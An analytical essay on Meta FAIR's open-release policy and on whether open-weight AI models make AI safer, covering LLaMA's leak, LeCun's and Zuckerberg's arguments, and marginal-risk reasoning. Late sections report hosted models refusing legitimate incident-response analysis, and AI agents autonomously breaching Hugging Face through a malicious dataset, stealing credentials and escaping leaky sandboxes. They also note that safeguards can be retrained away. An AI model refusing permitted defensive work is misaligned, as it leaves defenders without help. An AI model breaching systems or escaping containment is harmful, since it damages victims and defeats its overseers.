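# Meta FAIR's open science and the argument that openness makes AI safer

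## What did FAIR promise to publish, and why?

FAIR is the fundamental research laboratory of Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Facebook founded it in late 2013 as Facebook AI Research, and the name now stands for Fundamental AI Research. Its policy was to publish its papers and release code, datasets and, later, trained models free of charge. For most of the first decade, its leaders defended this policy as good science and good for hiring. From 2023, they and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put more weight on the argument that openness makes AI safer.

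Zuckerberg went in person to NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, to recruit for the new lab, according to Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023). He hired Yann LeCun to run it. LeCun was a New York University professor who had developed convolutional neural networks, a technique for recognising images. In a 2015 Popular Science profile, *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*, LeCun said he would "pretty much have carte blanche" and that Zuckerberg expected the best AI research lab in the world in return. The lab then had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers. By 2024 it had 500 to 600 people, according to Computer Weekly's *Executive interview*, and its head was Joelle Pineau, a McGill University professor who had joined in 2017. FAIR left product development to other teams at Meta, which used its results.

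### What a release lets an outsider do

A reader who has only the paper must rebuild the experiment and guess at whatever the text leaves out. With the dataset, the reader can run the rebuilt experiment on the same examples, which rules out different data as the cause of a different result. Code removes most of the guessing because it contains the steps the researchers took, including those they forgot to mention in the paper.

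Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, measured how much sharing code helps others reproduce AI research. They picked 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight whose data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest without contacting the original researchers. They reproduced at least part of the results for six of the seven papers with both code and data available, and for five of the fifteen with data alone. Even badly documented code was enough. The gap is wide, but with only seven papers in the first group, one or two different outcomes would have narrowed it considerably.

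Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, retrain it for another purpose and study its inner workings, without the maker's permission and without paying for the original training. The weights do not show what the model learned from, so an outsider who wants to know that needs the training data, or at least a good description of them.

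People use the word "open" for several different arrangements:

- Open science means publishing research so that others can check it and build on it, with papers, code, data and trained models where possible.
- An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever the licence says and whether or not the training data are public.
- Open source, in the strict sense, is software that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose. A licence that forbids commercial use fails this test. Meta often uses the term for open-weight models all the same.
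- Hosted access means using a model through its owner's app or programming interface (API). The owner keeps the weights, and can change the model or switch it off.

Hosted access limited Meta's researchers when they compared one of their models with GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an API. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce OpenAI's published scores on one reading test. GPT-3 also did much worse than their model on a hate-speech test, and one of their guesses, which an API user cannot check, was that OpenAI had added safety controls to the API that the original model lacked.

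### The original reasons

LeCun's first reason for openness was recruitment. He told Popular Science that to attract the best people, a lab needs ambitious long-term goals, has to give researchers some freedom, and must be "very open" about its work. His second reason was that machine intelligence was among the most complicated scientific challenges of the time, and no single entity, "even a big company", could solve it alone. He called the film plot in which an isolated inventor in Alaska builds a working AI far ahead of everyone else "completely impossible".

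The second reason is a weaker case for Facebook's own openness than it looks, because even if progress needs the whole field, a company can read everyone else's papers and publish none. The first reason explains why a company would publish its own work, since researchers who want credit will otherwise go elsewhere. Some testimony supports this. Kim Hazelwood, FAIR's director of infrastructure, told Semafor in 2024 that openness had helped the lab recruit, and LeCun said in CBS News' *Some experts push for transparency, open sourcing in AI development* that he had "no interest in" working for a company that did not practise open research. Both were insiders describing a policy they liked, but LeCun's preference matters because he was also the lab's most important hire.

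Facebook restated the policy in 2018, on the lab's fifth anniversary. It wrote that its teams published "early and often" and open-sourced their research code, datasets and tools "where possible", and that working in the open lets everyone make faster progress. Facebook did not say what would make a release impossible, or who would decide. LeCun had been similarly careful in 2015, when he said that the lab published "pretty much everything" but open-sourced "a lot of" its code.

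These arguments were about hiring and the speed of research. Neither LeCun nor Facebook claimed that openness would prevent a catastrophe. LeCun's remark about Alaska comes closest to the later debate, because in it he denied that a lone actor could leap ahead, but he meant it as a judgement of how hard the science was.

### PyTorch

PyTorch is a free software library for building and training neural networks. A researcher describes a model in code, and the library works out how to adjust the model's weights to reduce its errors and runs the arithmetic on graphics chips. A handful of FAIR researchers started it in 2016 on top of Torch, an older open-source library, and Facebook announced it in early 2017. According to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022), about 2,400 people had contributed to it by September 2022, and more than 80 percent of researchers submitting to the major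 machine-learning conferences used it.

In that announcement, Meta also transferred PyTorch to a new foundation under the nonprofit Linux Foundation (2022), with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joining Meta on the governing board. The foundation took over business and marketing, while the engineers who maintained the code kept control of its technical direction. Google joined even though it had its own frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX, and it kept investing in them. PyTorch continued to spread after the transfer, and PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Grows as the Dominant Open Source Framework for AI and ML* (2024) put its share of model training at 63 percent. The foundation released four more major versions in 2025.

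Of the releases discussed here, PyTorch best supports the 2018 claim. Meta's rivals, including OpenAI by Meta's account, build on it and help maintain it. But the figures only count users, so they can't show how much slower the field would have moved if everyone had settled on TensorFlow, which was also free. PyTorch is also a tool, not a trained model. Someone who downloads it still needs data, chips and skill to do anything with it, so its success is weak evidence about what happens when a company releases a model's weights.

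### OPT-175B

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), designed to match GPT-3 in size and roughly match its performance. Zhang and colleagues made the smaller versions, up to 66 billion parameters, available to download. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry labs had to apply for access to the full model, and the licence ruled out commercial use. The release was open science, but with these restrictions it was not open source in the strict sense.

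Unusually, Meta also published the team's logbook, which covered about two months of training on 992 graphics chips. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the training became unstable, they lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and restarted from an earlier saved copy. At one point they switched to a different training algorithm, saw progress stall and switched back. Papers normally leave out such details. Sameer Singh, a language-model researcher quoted in UC Irvine's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*, thought the notes might prove more useful than the model.

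The paper also reported that OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did, and the team judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment". They had left out the known remedies because they wanted a faithful replica of GPT-3.

By 2022, Meta was citing harm as a reason both to share large models and to restrict their use. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta said that restricted access was hindering work on bias and toxicity, and that it had chosen a noncommercial licence to "prevent misuse". Pineau made the scientific case for sharing in a remark to MIT Technology Review, repeated in IET's *Meta opens access to its massive AI language model*, that the ability of others to scrutinise your work "is an important part of research". Staff checked each request for the model by hand. By late July, more than 4,500 people and institutions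 had asked for it, and Meta (2022) had approved 668 entities in 49 countries.

### The first LLaMA and its leak

In February 2023, Meta used nearly the same terms for LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained the models only on publicly available data. *LLaMA* lists the sources and their shares: 67 percent from the web archive CommonCrawl, 15 percent from a cleaned web collection called C4, and smaller portions from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question site Stack Exchange. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size, and it could run on a single graphics chip. The researchers hoped this would widen access to such models, but it also meant that almost anyone could use a leaked copy.

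Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) promised access case by case, for noncommercial research, again to "prevent misuse". About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta stood by its release strategy and told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta also asked GitHub to take down a copy hosted there. LLaMA had become an open-weight model in practice, although its licence still limited it to research.

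Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the LLaMA leak was the worst possible outcome. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, he described a model still fairly closed to the general public "but accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". But slightly weaker models had been public for years with almost no documented misuse, according to *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published within days of the leak.

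Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg that June, in a letter reproduced in Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They accepted that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models, but complained that Meta should have foreseen the spread and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They asked whether it had considered an API or a restricted test environment instead. An owner can update a hosted model after abuse comes to light, but can't recall weights that others have downloaded. The leak supports the senators' argument on this point, because a screening process like the one for OPT-175B protects a model only until one recipient shares it.

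The lab's policy and the company's also began to separate with LLaMA. Pineau told Computer Weekly that the first model came from FAIR, but that Meta's product-focused generative AI team developed Llama 2 and Llama 3.

### Pineau's reproducibility programme

Pineau's interest in openness predates these models and began with the worry that many published machine-learning results did not hold up when other people tried to reproduce them. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes what they did about it at NeurIPS in 2019. The conference began to expect, but not require, code with accepted papers that presented new algorithms. Volunteers, many of them students on graduate courses, signed up to reproduce 173 of the papers. Every author had to fill in a checklist, with questions such as whether the paper explained how the experiments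 were run and defined its error bars.

The share of accepted papers with code went from under 50 percent in 2018 to 74.4 percent in 2019, but a longer series makes it doubtful that the programme caused the rise. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five conferences and found that the share with open code rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 69 percent in 2024. At NeurIPS it grew by 5.04 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 4.91 afterwards. ICML encouraged code from 2019 but had no checklist until 2023, and its share grew by 5.67 points a year without one. Growth at NeurIPS might have slowed without the checklist, once the researchers who were easiest to persuade were already sharing code, but the figures can be explained without assuming this. The checklist may have had more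 effect on routine details such as the hardware used. The share of NeurIPS papers describing it grew by 0.81 points a year before the checklist and by 11.74 afterwards.

Pineau went further in November 2023, when the lab marked its tenth anniversary. She wrote for Meta that sharing papers, code, models and demos "helps us set the highest standards of quality and responsibility" and helps the company build safer AI. This is plausible, because people who expect strangers to read their code will probably check it first. But in 2020 Pineau and colleagues had written that their own study gave no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of papers. Reviewers also often ignore shared code. In the NeurIPS survey, they reported 5,298 cases in which code came with a submission, and they had looked at it in 2,255.

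## Why do Meta's leaders say openness makes AI safer?

Meta's leaders have made two main arguments. The scrutiny argument is that open systems become safer because more people can find and fix their flaws. The balance-of-power argument is that AI is safer when many people and institutions have it and can check one another. Yann LeCun made versions of both in 2023, as did Mark Zuckerberg in 2024. By August 2026 Zuckerberg relied mainly on the balance-of-power argument. His version requires that everyone can use powerful AI, and Meta could provide much of that access without letting anyone download the models.

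### LeCun at the Senate

LeCun made the safety case for openness to the US Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023, two months after Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he called safety and access the defining issues for AI and proposed open sharing as a way to start addressing both. Most businesses and universities can't afford to train a leading model. If a company gives them one, he argued, they can test it, report its vulnerabilities and help fix them publicly, so the technology develops "faster, more reliably, and more securely". He cited the precedent of the internet, which runs on open-source software such as Linux and Apache. According to the transcript in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he told the senators that open platforms had beaten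 commercial ones on the internet partly because they were more secure.

In response to the worry that open models would help rival states, he argued that sharing would let Americans improve the models faster than adversaries could obtain and build on them. But he also saw a role for proprietary models.

Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, said that talk of democratising access reminded him of the social media companies, which had put off adding guardrails. LeCun replied mostly about the speed of progress, but he gave a fuller answer when Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether any developer's safety team could tell if opening a model was a good idea. LeCun said Meta had removed the most toxic material from Llama 2's training data, and a separate group had spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave. Meta then let friendly hackers attack it at the DEF CON security conference,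 fixed what they found and offered rewards for reports of further weaknesses. He added that open language models had existed for three years by then and that "the harm has not materialized so far".

A company that keeps its weights private can take nearly all of these steps. Releasing the weights also lets people outside the company work on the model itself. LeCun said their feedback was arriving "absolutely all the time" and making the systems safer, but in that answer he gave no example of a flaw they had found.

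Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside him, agreed that openness suited basic infrastructure such as internet protocols. But he preferred OpenAI's approach for specific powerful models, in which researchers can experiment through an API while the company sets rules for use and excludes some users.

### Control by a few companies

LeCun made a different argument on social media that autumn. The physicist Max Tegmark had written on 29 October, in a post reproduced by DailyAI, that warnings of human extinction "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that the lobbying came from the other side. According to Futurism, he accused OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of attempting "regulatory capture", meaning that they were using fear of AI to obtain rules that would protect their own companies.

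If the campaign succeeded, LeCun wrote, the result would be a real catastrophe: "a small number of companies will control AI", as Business Insider quoted him. His reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. Fear of extinction leads governments to regulate AI research and development.
2. Such rules crush open models, because a community of volunteers and small firms cannot satisfy them and a large company can.
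3. A handful of companies in the United States and China then own the platforms through which people use AI.
4. That endangers democracy and cultural diversity, because nobody outside those companies can make the systems reflect other languages, values or opinions.

He said that this prospect "keeps me up at night", according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

The argument depends on how dangerous open models are. Someone who thinks they could help to kill millions of people might accept a few companies holding great power if that would prevent it. LeCun called the doomsday scenarios "preposterous" for two reasons. First, he thought AI was still weak. He had told the Senate that even the most powerful systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence", and that no machine could learn to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as a child can.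 Second, he expected stronger systems to work differently. He was researching a design that people could control through built-in objectives and guardrails, so he thought it a mistake to judge future AI by the faults of today's language models. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, he said that some technology leaders were sincerely worried but had an "unwarranted superiority complex" that led them to think superhuman AI was imminent and that they could be trusted with it when the public could not.

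Regulatory capture was a poor explanation for the views of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. Hinton pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. LeCun answered that the two were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to put AI research "under lock and key", Business Insider reported. LeCun put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, but Bengio thought it dangerous to dismiss the risk without strong evidence that the disaster could not happen.

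### LeCun since leaving Meta

The Decoder reported that LeCun left Meta after twelve years, while the company was turning towards more closed, product-driven work. In January 2026 he launched AMI Labs, a Paris company that develops AI for the physical world. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes the company as an alternative to increasingly closed labs.

He gave his fullest argument about concentration in a keynote at the United Nations that June, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes. He said that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants. Every assistant has biases, so people need many different ones, just as they need a varied press. Most countries cannot afford to build a leading model alone, so their remaining option is a shared open model that each can adapt. Delegates from Morocco, Sierra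 Leone and Jamaica agreed, according to *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

LeCun proposes Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world train one model together. Each partner trains on its own data with its own computers and shares only the resulting weights, so the data never leave the country or institution that owns them. LeCun said he had tried to persuade Meta's leadership to play an important part in such a scheme, but "that didn't quite fly".

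He also told the UN audience that the dangers of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons were "very widely overstated", and he compared limits on access to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. His view of what AI can do had shifted a little since 2023. He now accepted that language models could invent new things in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but he still did not expect human-level intelligence within two or three years. The exception for coding matters to his case because cyberattacks also require skill with code.

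That July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, without a person directing them. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed the sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them), which he called "leaky and horribly designed". On this view, labs should fix the problem with better engineering, and the incidents are no reason to restrict who may have AI.

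By November LeCun's accusations against Amodei had become more personal. Amodei had warned Congress in 2023 that a company loses control of a model once it releases the weights. Replying to a video of that testimony, LeCun wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", and did so to stay in control. Anthropic says it never sought a ban, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026).

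### Zuckerberg's 2024 essay

Zuckerberg was willing to defend openness for much stronger systems than those LeCun had described to the Senate. In January 2024 he said Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly", as GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* reported. That July, in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he gave business reasons for releasing the Llama models and then explained why he thought open models would be safer than closed ones.

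He began by dividing harm into unintentional and intentional. Unintentional harm occurs when an AI system hurts people although nobody running it wanted that. Bad health advice is an everyday example. More speculative examples are a model that copies itself or pursues a goal so single-mindedly that humanity suffers. Intentional harm occurs when someone uses a model to hurt others.

Zuckerberg held that most worries about AI, including most of the catastrophic scenarios, concern unintentional harm, and that openness reduces this risk because outsiders can examine an open model. He reasoned that open-source software has historically been more secure because many people examine it, so open models should be safer too. This comparison assumes that people can find faults in a model's weights somewhat as programmers find faults in code.

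Scrutiny does not stop people who download a model to misuse it. For intentional harm, Zuckerberg therefore asked whether a model helps a wrongdoer more than a quick web search would, since models learn from material already on the internet. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk. If a search engine quickly returns instructions for making a poison, a model that repeats them adds almost no risk, however alarming the text looks. Meta would test for added harm before release, he wrote, and anyone could repeat the tests afterwards.

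He accepted that this comparison might not reassure people for ever, because individuals might eventually use AI to devise new kinds of harm that no search would turn up. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his argument that if everyone has models of a similar generation, "governments and institutions with more compute resources" can check bad actors who have less. His example was Meta's social networks, where the company's larger AI systems catch less sophisticated attackers. On this argument, open release gives everyone similar models, and defenders win because they can run more copies or run them for longer. The argument therefore holds only if more computing power produces better defence, whatever form the attack takes.

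Zuckerberg treated states such as China separately because they have ample computing power of their own. He thought that closing American models would not stop China from getting them, because its spies are skilled, a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies guard their secrets badly. If he was right, closing the models would leave the leading ones with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without. LeCun had made a different argument to the Senate, that Americans could stay ahead of anyone who copied their open models.

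### Doubts about superintelligence in 2025

A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded. In a July 2025 memo on "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human ability and serves an individual's goals, he wrote that such systems would raise "novel safety concerns". Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). He still thought a free society required giving people as much power as possible.

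Investors asked him about it on an earnings call the same day. He said his thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had always opened some of its work and kept some back. He expected it to keep sharing leading models, but gave two reasons for caution. Some models were becoming too big for most others to run, so releasing them might be "primarily helping competitors". And real superintelligence would bring "a whole different set of safety concerns".

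The claim of continuity is fair as a description of policy. LeCun had told the Senate in 2023 that not every model should be open, and Nolan notes that Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that a large change in capabilities might make release unsafe. But Zuckerberg's reasoning changed. In the 2024 essay, he argued for spreading models widely because individuals might invent new harms with AI, and larger institutions would need to keep up. In 2025, he treated greater capability as a reason to hold models back, and he did not specify which danger would justify doing so. His remark about size also bears on scrutiny, though he did not draw the connection, because few outsiders can inspect a model that few can run.

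### The balance-of-power essay of 2026

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his longest defence of wide access at about 6,500 words. He argues that no single superintelligence could serve everyone's values at once, because those values conflict, and that it is therefore a mistake to hope engineers will perfect one benevolent system. Democracies deal with conflicting interests by letting people and institutions check each other, and he wants the same for AI.

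The argument relies largely on two thought experiments. In the first, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, that advantage would vanish and justice would be fairer than it is today, when some people can pay for far better lawyers than others. In the second, if only one person had superintelligent cybersecurity skills, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had those skills, Zuckerberg says, people would use them to find and fix vulnerabilities first, and every system would become more secure.

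In the courtroom example, two equal lawyers argue before a judge, and their skills roughly cancel out. Nothing comparable ensures that equal skill in hacking favours the defender, so the cybersecurity example needs further support. Zuckerberg offers several reasons: more people will find flaws, law enforcement and other defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models, and superintelligence will eventually make most code verifiably secure. He also points to Hugging Face, which used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after its security incident. For the near term, he proposes that labs give governments unfinished versions of new models so that officials can secure critical systems early. This would give defenders a head start, which equal access alone would not provide.

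He is more tentative about biological and chemical weapons. He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, but he admits that there are few precedents to judge by. He proposes tighter control of physical materials and faster development of treatments, and relies little on rival users checking one another. He would change course if harmful cases began to appear.

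He then applies the balance of power to AI itself, arguing that humanity is most likely to stay in control if many people and businesses have agents with different goals that compete and restrain each other, and if several labs build models with different values. He says each agent should share its user's goals, not its maker's, within legal and safety limits. He reasons that people will not give sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, the labs must have solved alignment to individuals' interests. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asking why anyone at Meta thought they could control something so much smarter than themselves.

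Zuckerberg himself describes one way the balance could fail. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times more intelligence from the same electricity, and so outweigh every other system combined. He hopes several labs would reach that stage at about the same time. He also wants Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while using most of it for tasks people choose.

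He concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to go on "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", even in the name of safety, because no other system could then check theirs. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

### From inspecting models to using them

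In the scrutiny argument, outsiders make AI safer by probing models, altering them and publishing what they find. The 2026 essay is mainly about people making society safer by using AI to hold their own against one another. A litigant with a superintelligent AI lawyer needs its advice, which an app can deliver, but doesn't need its weights. Accordingly, Zuckerberg's list of policies starts with offering personal superintelligence to billions of people, free or as cheaply as possible. Open source comes second, with a promise to release "some" models soon. Scrutiny still has a role in the essay, but when Zuckerberg discusses alignment, it comes from ordinary users watching how their agents behave.

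This also makes the essay easier to reconcile with the caution of 2025. A lab that withholds its weights but sells everyone access to its model is not keeping the model for itself in the sense Zuckerberg condemns.

Hosted access supplies only part of the balance. He also wants people to be able to check businesses and governments, but the company that runs an agent keeps control of it. The private mode he promises would prevent Meta from reading a user's conversations, but Meta would still control the agent. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026 the United States was blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, a policy that LeCun attacked at a Paris trade fair (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). People with downloaded weights could have kept working. Even if it is helpful, a free assistant that one American company runs for billions of people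 is close to what LeCun warned the United Nations about.

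## Do the safety arguments hold up?

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Some safety research is possible only with a model's weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, need them to study how a model computes its answers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that a company's safety filters can block legitimate experiments, and that researchers cannot repeat a study once the company has retired the hosted model they used. Joelle Pineau was a co-author of the paper.

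Researchers also use weights to study the main weakness of open models: anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. They have to retrain a model to find out whether its safeguards survive hostile retraining. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a finding that removing harmful material from the training data protects against such retraining about ten times more effectively than defences added later, though the model may lose some useful abilities. OpenAI used some techniques of this kind in the open-weight models it released in 2025, and reported that even maliciously retrained versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. But Bengio and colleagues say that testers still can't reliably judge how well such safeguards would work against real attackers.

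A lot of useful testing doesn't require a model's weights. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight and closed models on the same 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tasks ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that call for ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack, on average, as a closed model almost seven months older. Having the weights let the testers run GLM-5.2 without going through Z.ai, but they could also measure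 closed models on the same tests without downloading their weights.

Zuckerberg's comparison with open-source software is weakest when it comes to fixing flaws. A programmer who finds a security hole in Linux can rewrite the faulty lines and show everyone the change. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and no single section of them contains, say, the model's willingness to help with fraud. Researchers can observe the behaviour and retrain the model to reduce it, but they can't read the new weights to confirm that the fault has gone.

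A fix also has to reach users. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall old copies, as the LLaMA leak showed, or make anyone adopt a new one, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Some users of open-source software are slow to update too, but they generally want the patch because the vulnerability exposes them. A model's safeguards restrict the person running it, so someone who downloaded the model to commit fraud will keep the old copy.

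Scrutiny helps most where the user and the public want the same thing. A hospital that learns its open model gives wrong drug doses will install a better version. In 2024, Zuckerberg applied the scrutiny argument in roughly this way, to unintentional harm. Even in these cases, outsiders who have only the weights are limited in what they can find. Kapoor and colleagues note that without the training data, researchers can't compare a model's biases with those in its sources or tell whether it had already seen the questions in a test. Meta's Llama releases included neither the training data nor the training code.

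### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues turned marginal risk, the standard Zuckerberg applied to deliberate misuse, into a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack, with what resources and by what method.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
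5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years and there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people without any skill make pictures of a particular person on a phone or laptop, and victims had already suffered clear harm.

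The paper acknowledges that its method covers only known risks, leaves out AI takeover, and does not weigh harms against benefits. The method is therefore not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. The paper's conclusion about hacking assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024, but it needs to be rechecked for each generation of models.

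If a company compares each new model only with the models people can already download, every release may look harmless even as the danger grows. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of some attack by a tenth. By the end, the chance is about 2.6 times what it was. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation, but accept that the benefits of releasing models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk.

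### When one success is enough

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, raised a different objection to Zuckerberg's 2024 essay. He told TIME that in a catastrophe "offense needs only to get lucky once", whereas the defence has to succeed every time.

Suppose 100 people independently attempt an attack, and defenders stop each attempt with probability 0.99. On average one attempt will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

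If defenders stop 99% of attacks, one in 100 still succeeds. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one successful attack does. Most societies routinely accept losses like a company spending $100,000 on cleanup. But if one attack starts an epidemic that kills a million people, stopping 99% isn't nearly good enough.

Open release can change both the number of attempts and the quality of the defence. If it triples the attempts to 300 and defences stay the same, the chance of at least one success rises from 63% to 95%. To bring it back down to 63%, defenders would have to let through one attempt in 300 instead of one in 100. Zuckerberg is in effect betting that wide access improves defence at least as fast as it multiplies attempts.

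In computer security he has some grounds for the bet. A serious intrusion takes many steps, and the defenders may need to notice only one. If each step of a 32-step attack has a 5% chance of being detected, an intruder gets through unseen about 19% of the time. Separate attacks aren't really independent, because after one break-in other organisations can close the same hole, though an attacker may reach many of them first.

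Defenders have fewer chances to recover from a mistake when the threat is a biological weapon. Miotti's example was a virus that kills within days while a treatment takes years to deploy, and Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity. Attackers do face obstacles before they can release a virus, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information, and they doubted that information was the main barrier. But models have improved a great deal since then, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

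Zuckerberg admitted in his 2026 essay for Meta that biology offers "few historical precedents", so nobody can estimate the figures in the example with much confidence. He plans to adjust if harmful cases emerge. That could work with a hosted model, but if people have already downloaded the weights, it is too late to withdraw the model when the first case emerges. His uncertainty is therefore a better argument for hosted access than for open weights, at least for models that might help to make biological weapons.

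### The cyber evidence of 2026

In cybersecurity, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a real case in which an open model helped investigate an attack. This is narrower than Zuckerberg's claim that Hugging Face used open models to "patch vulnerabilities". OpenAI's agents entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked requests full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the agents had touched, in hours instead of days. The company lists its repairs separately and does not credit any model with making them.

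It later named the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). The attacking agents ran on a combination of closed OpenAI models, including one that OpenAI described as more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes the disclosure. An open model that anyone could download had helped to contain the attack.

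This is good evidence for having the weights rather than relying on hosted access. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but the blocked requests were a real obstacle. A provider could remove it by clearing known defenders in advance, although they would still have to send the provider their sensitive data. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

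Attackers benefit from the same freedom. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the weaknesses were all familiar, ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, and the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily.

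The resellers matter for marginal risk because some attackers used them to get illegal access to hosted models, so closing every open model would not have stopped all the attackers. The agency did not say how many attacks depended on each source. One of its technology chiefs, David Chismon, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

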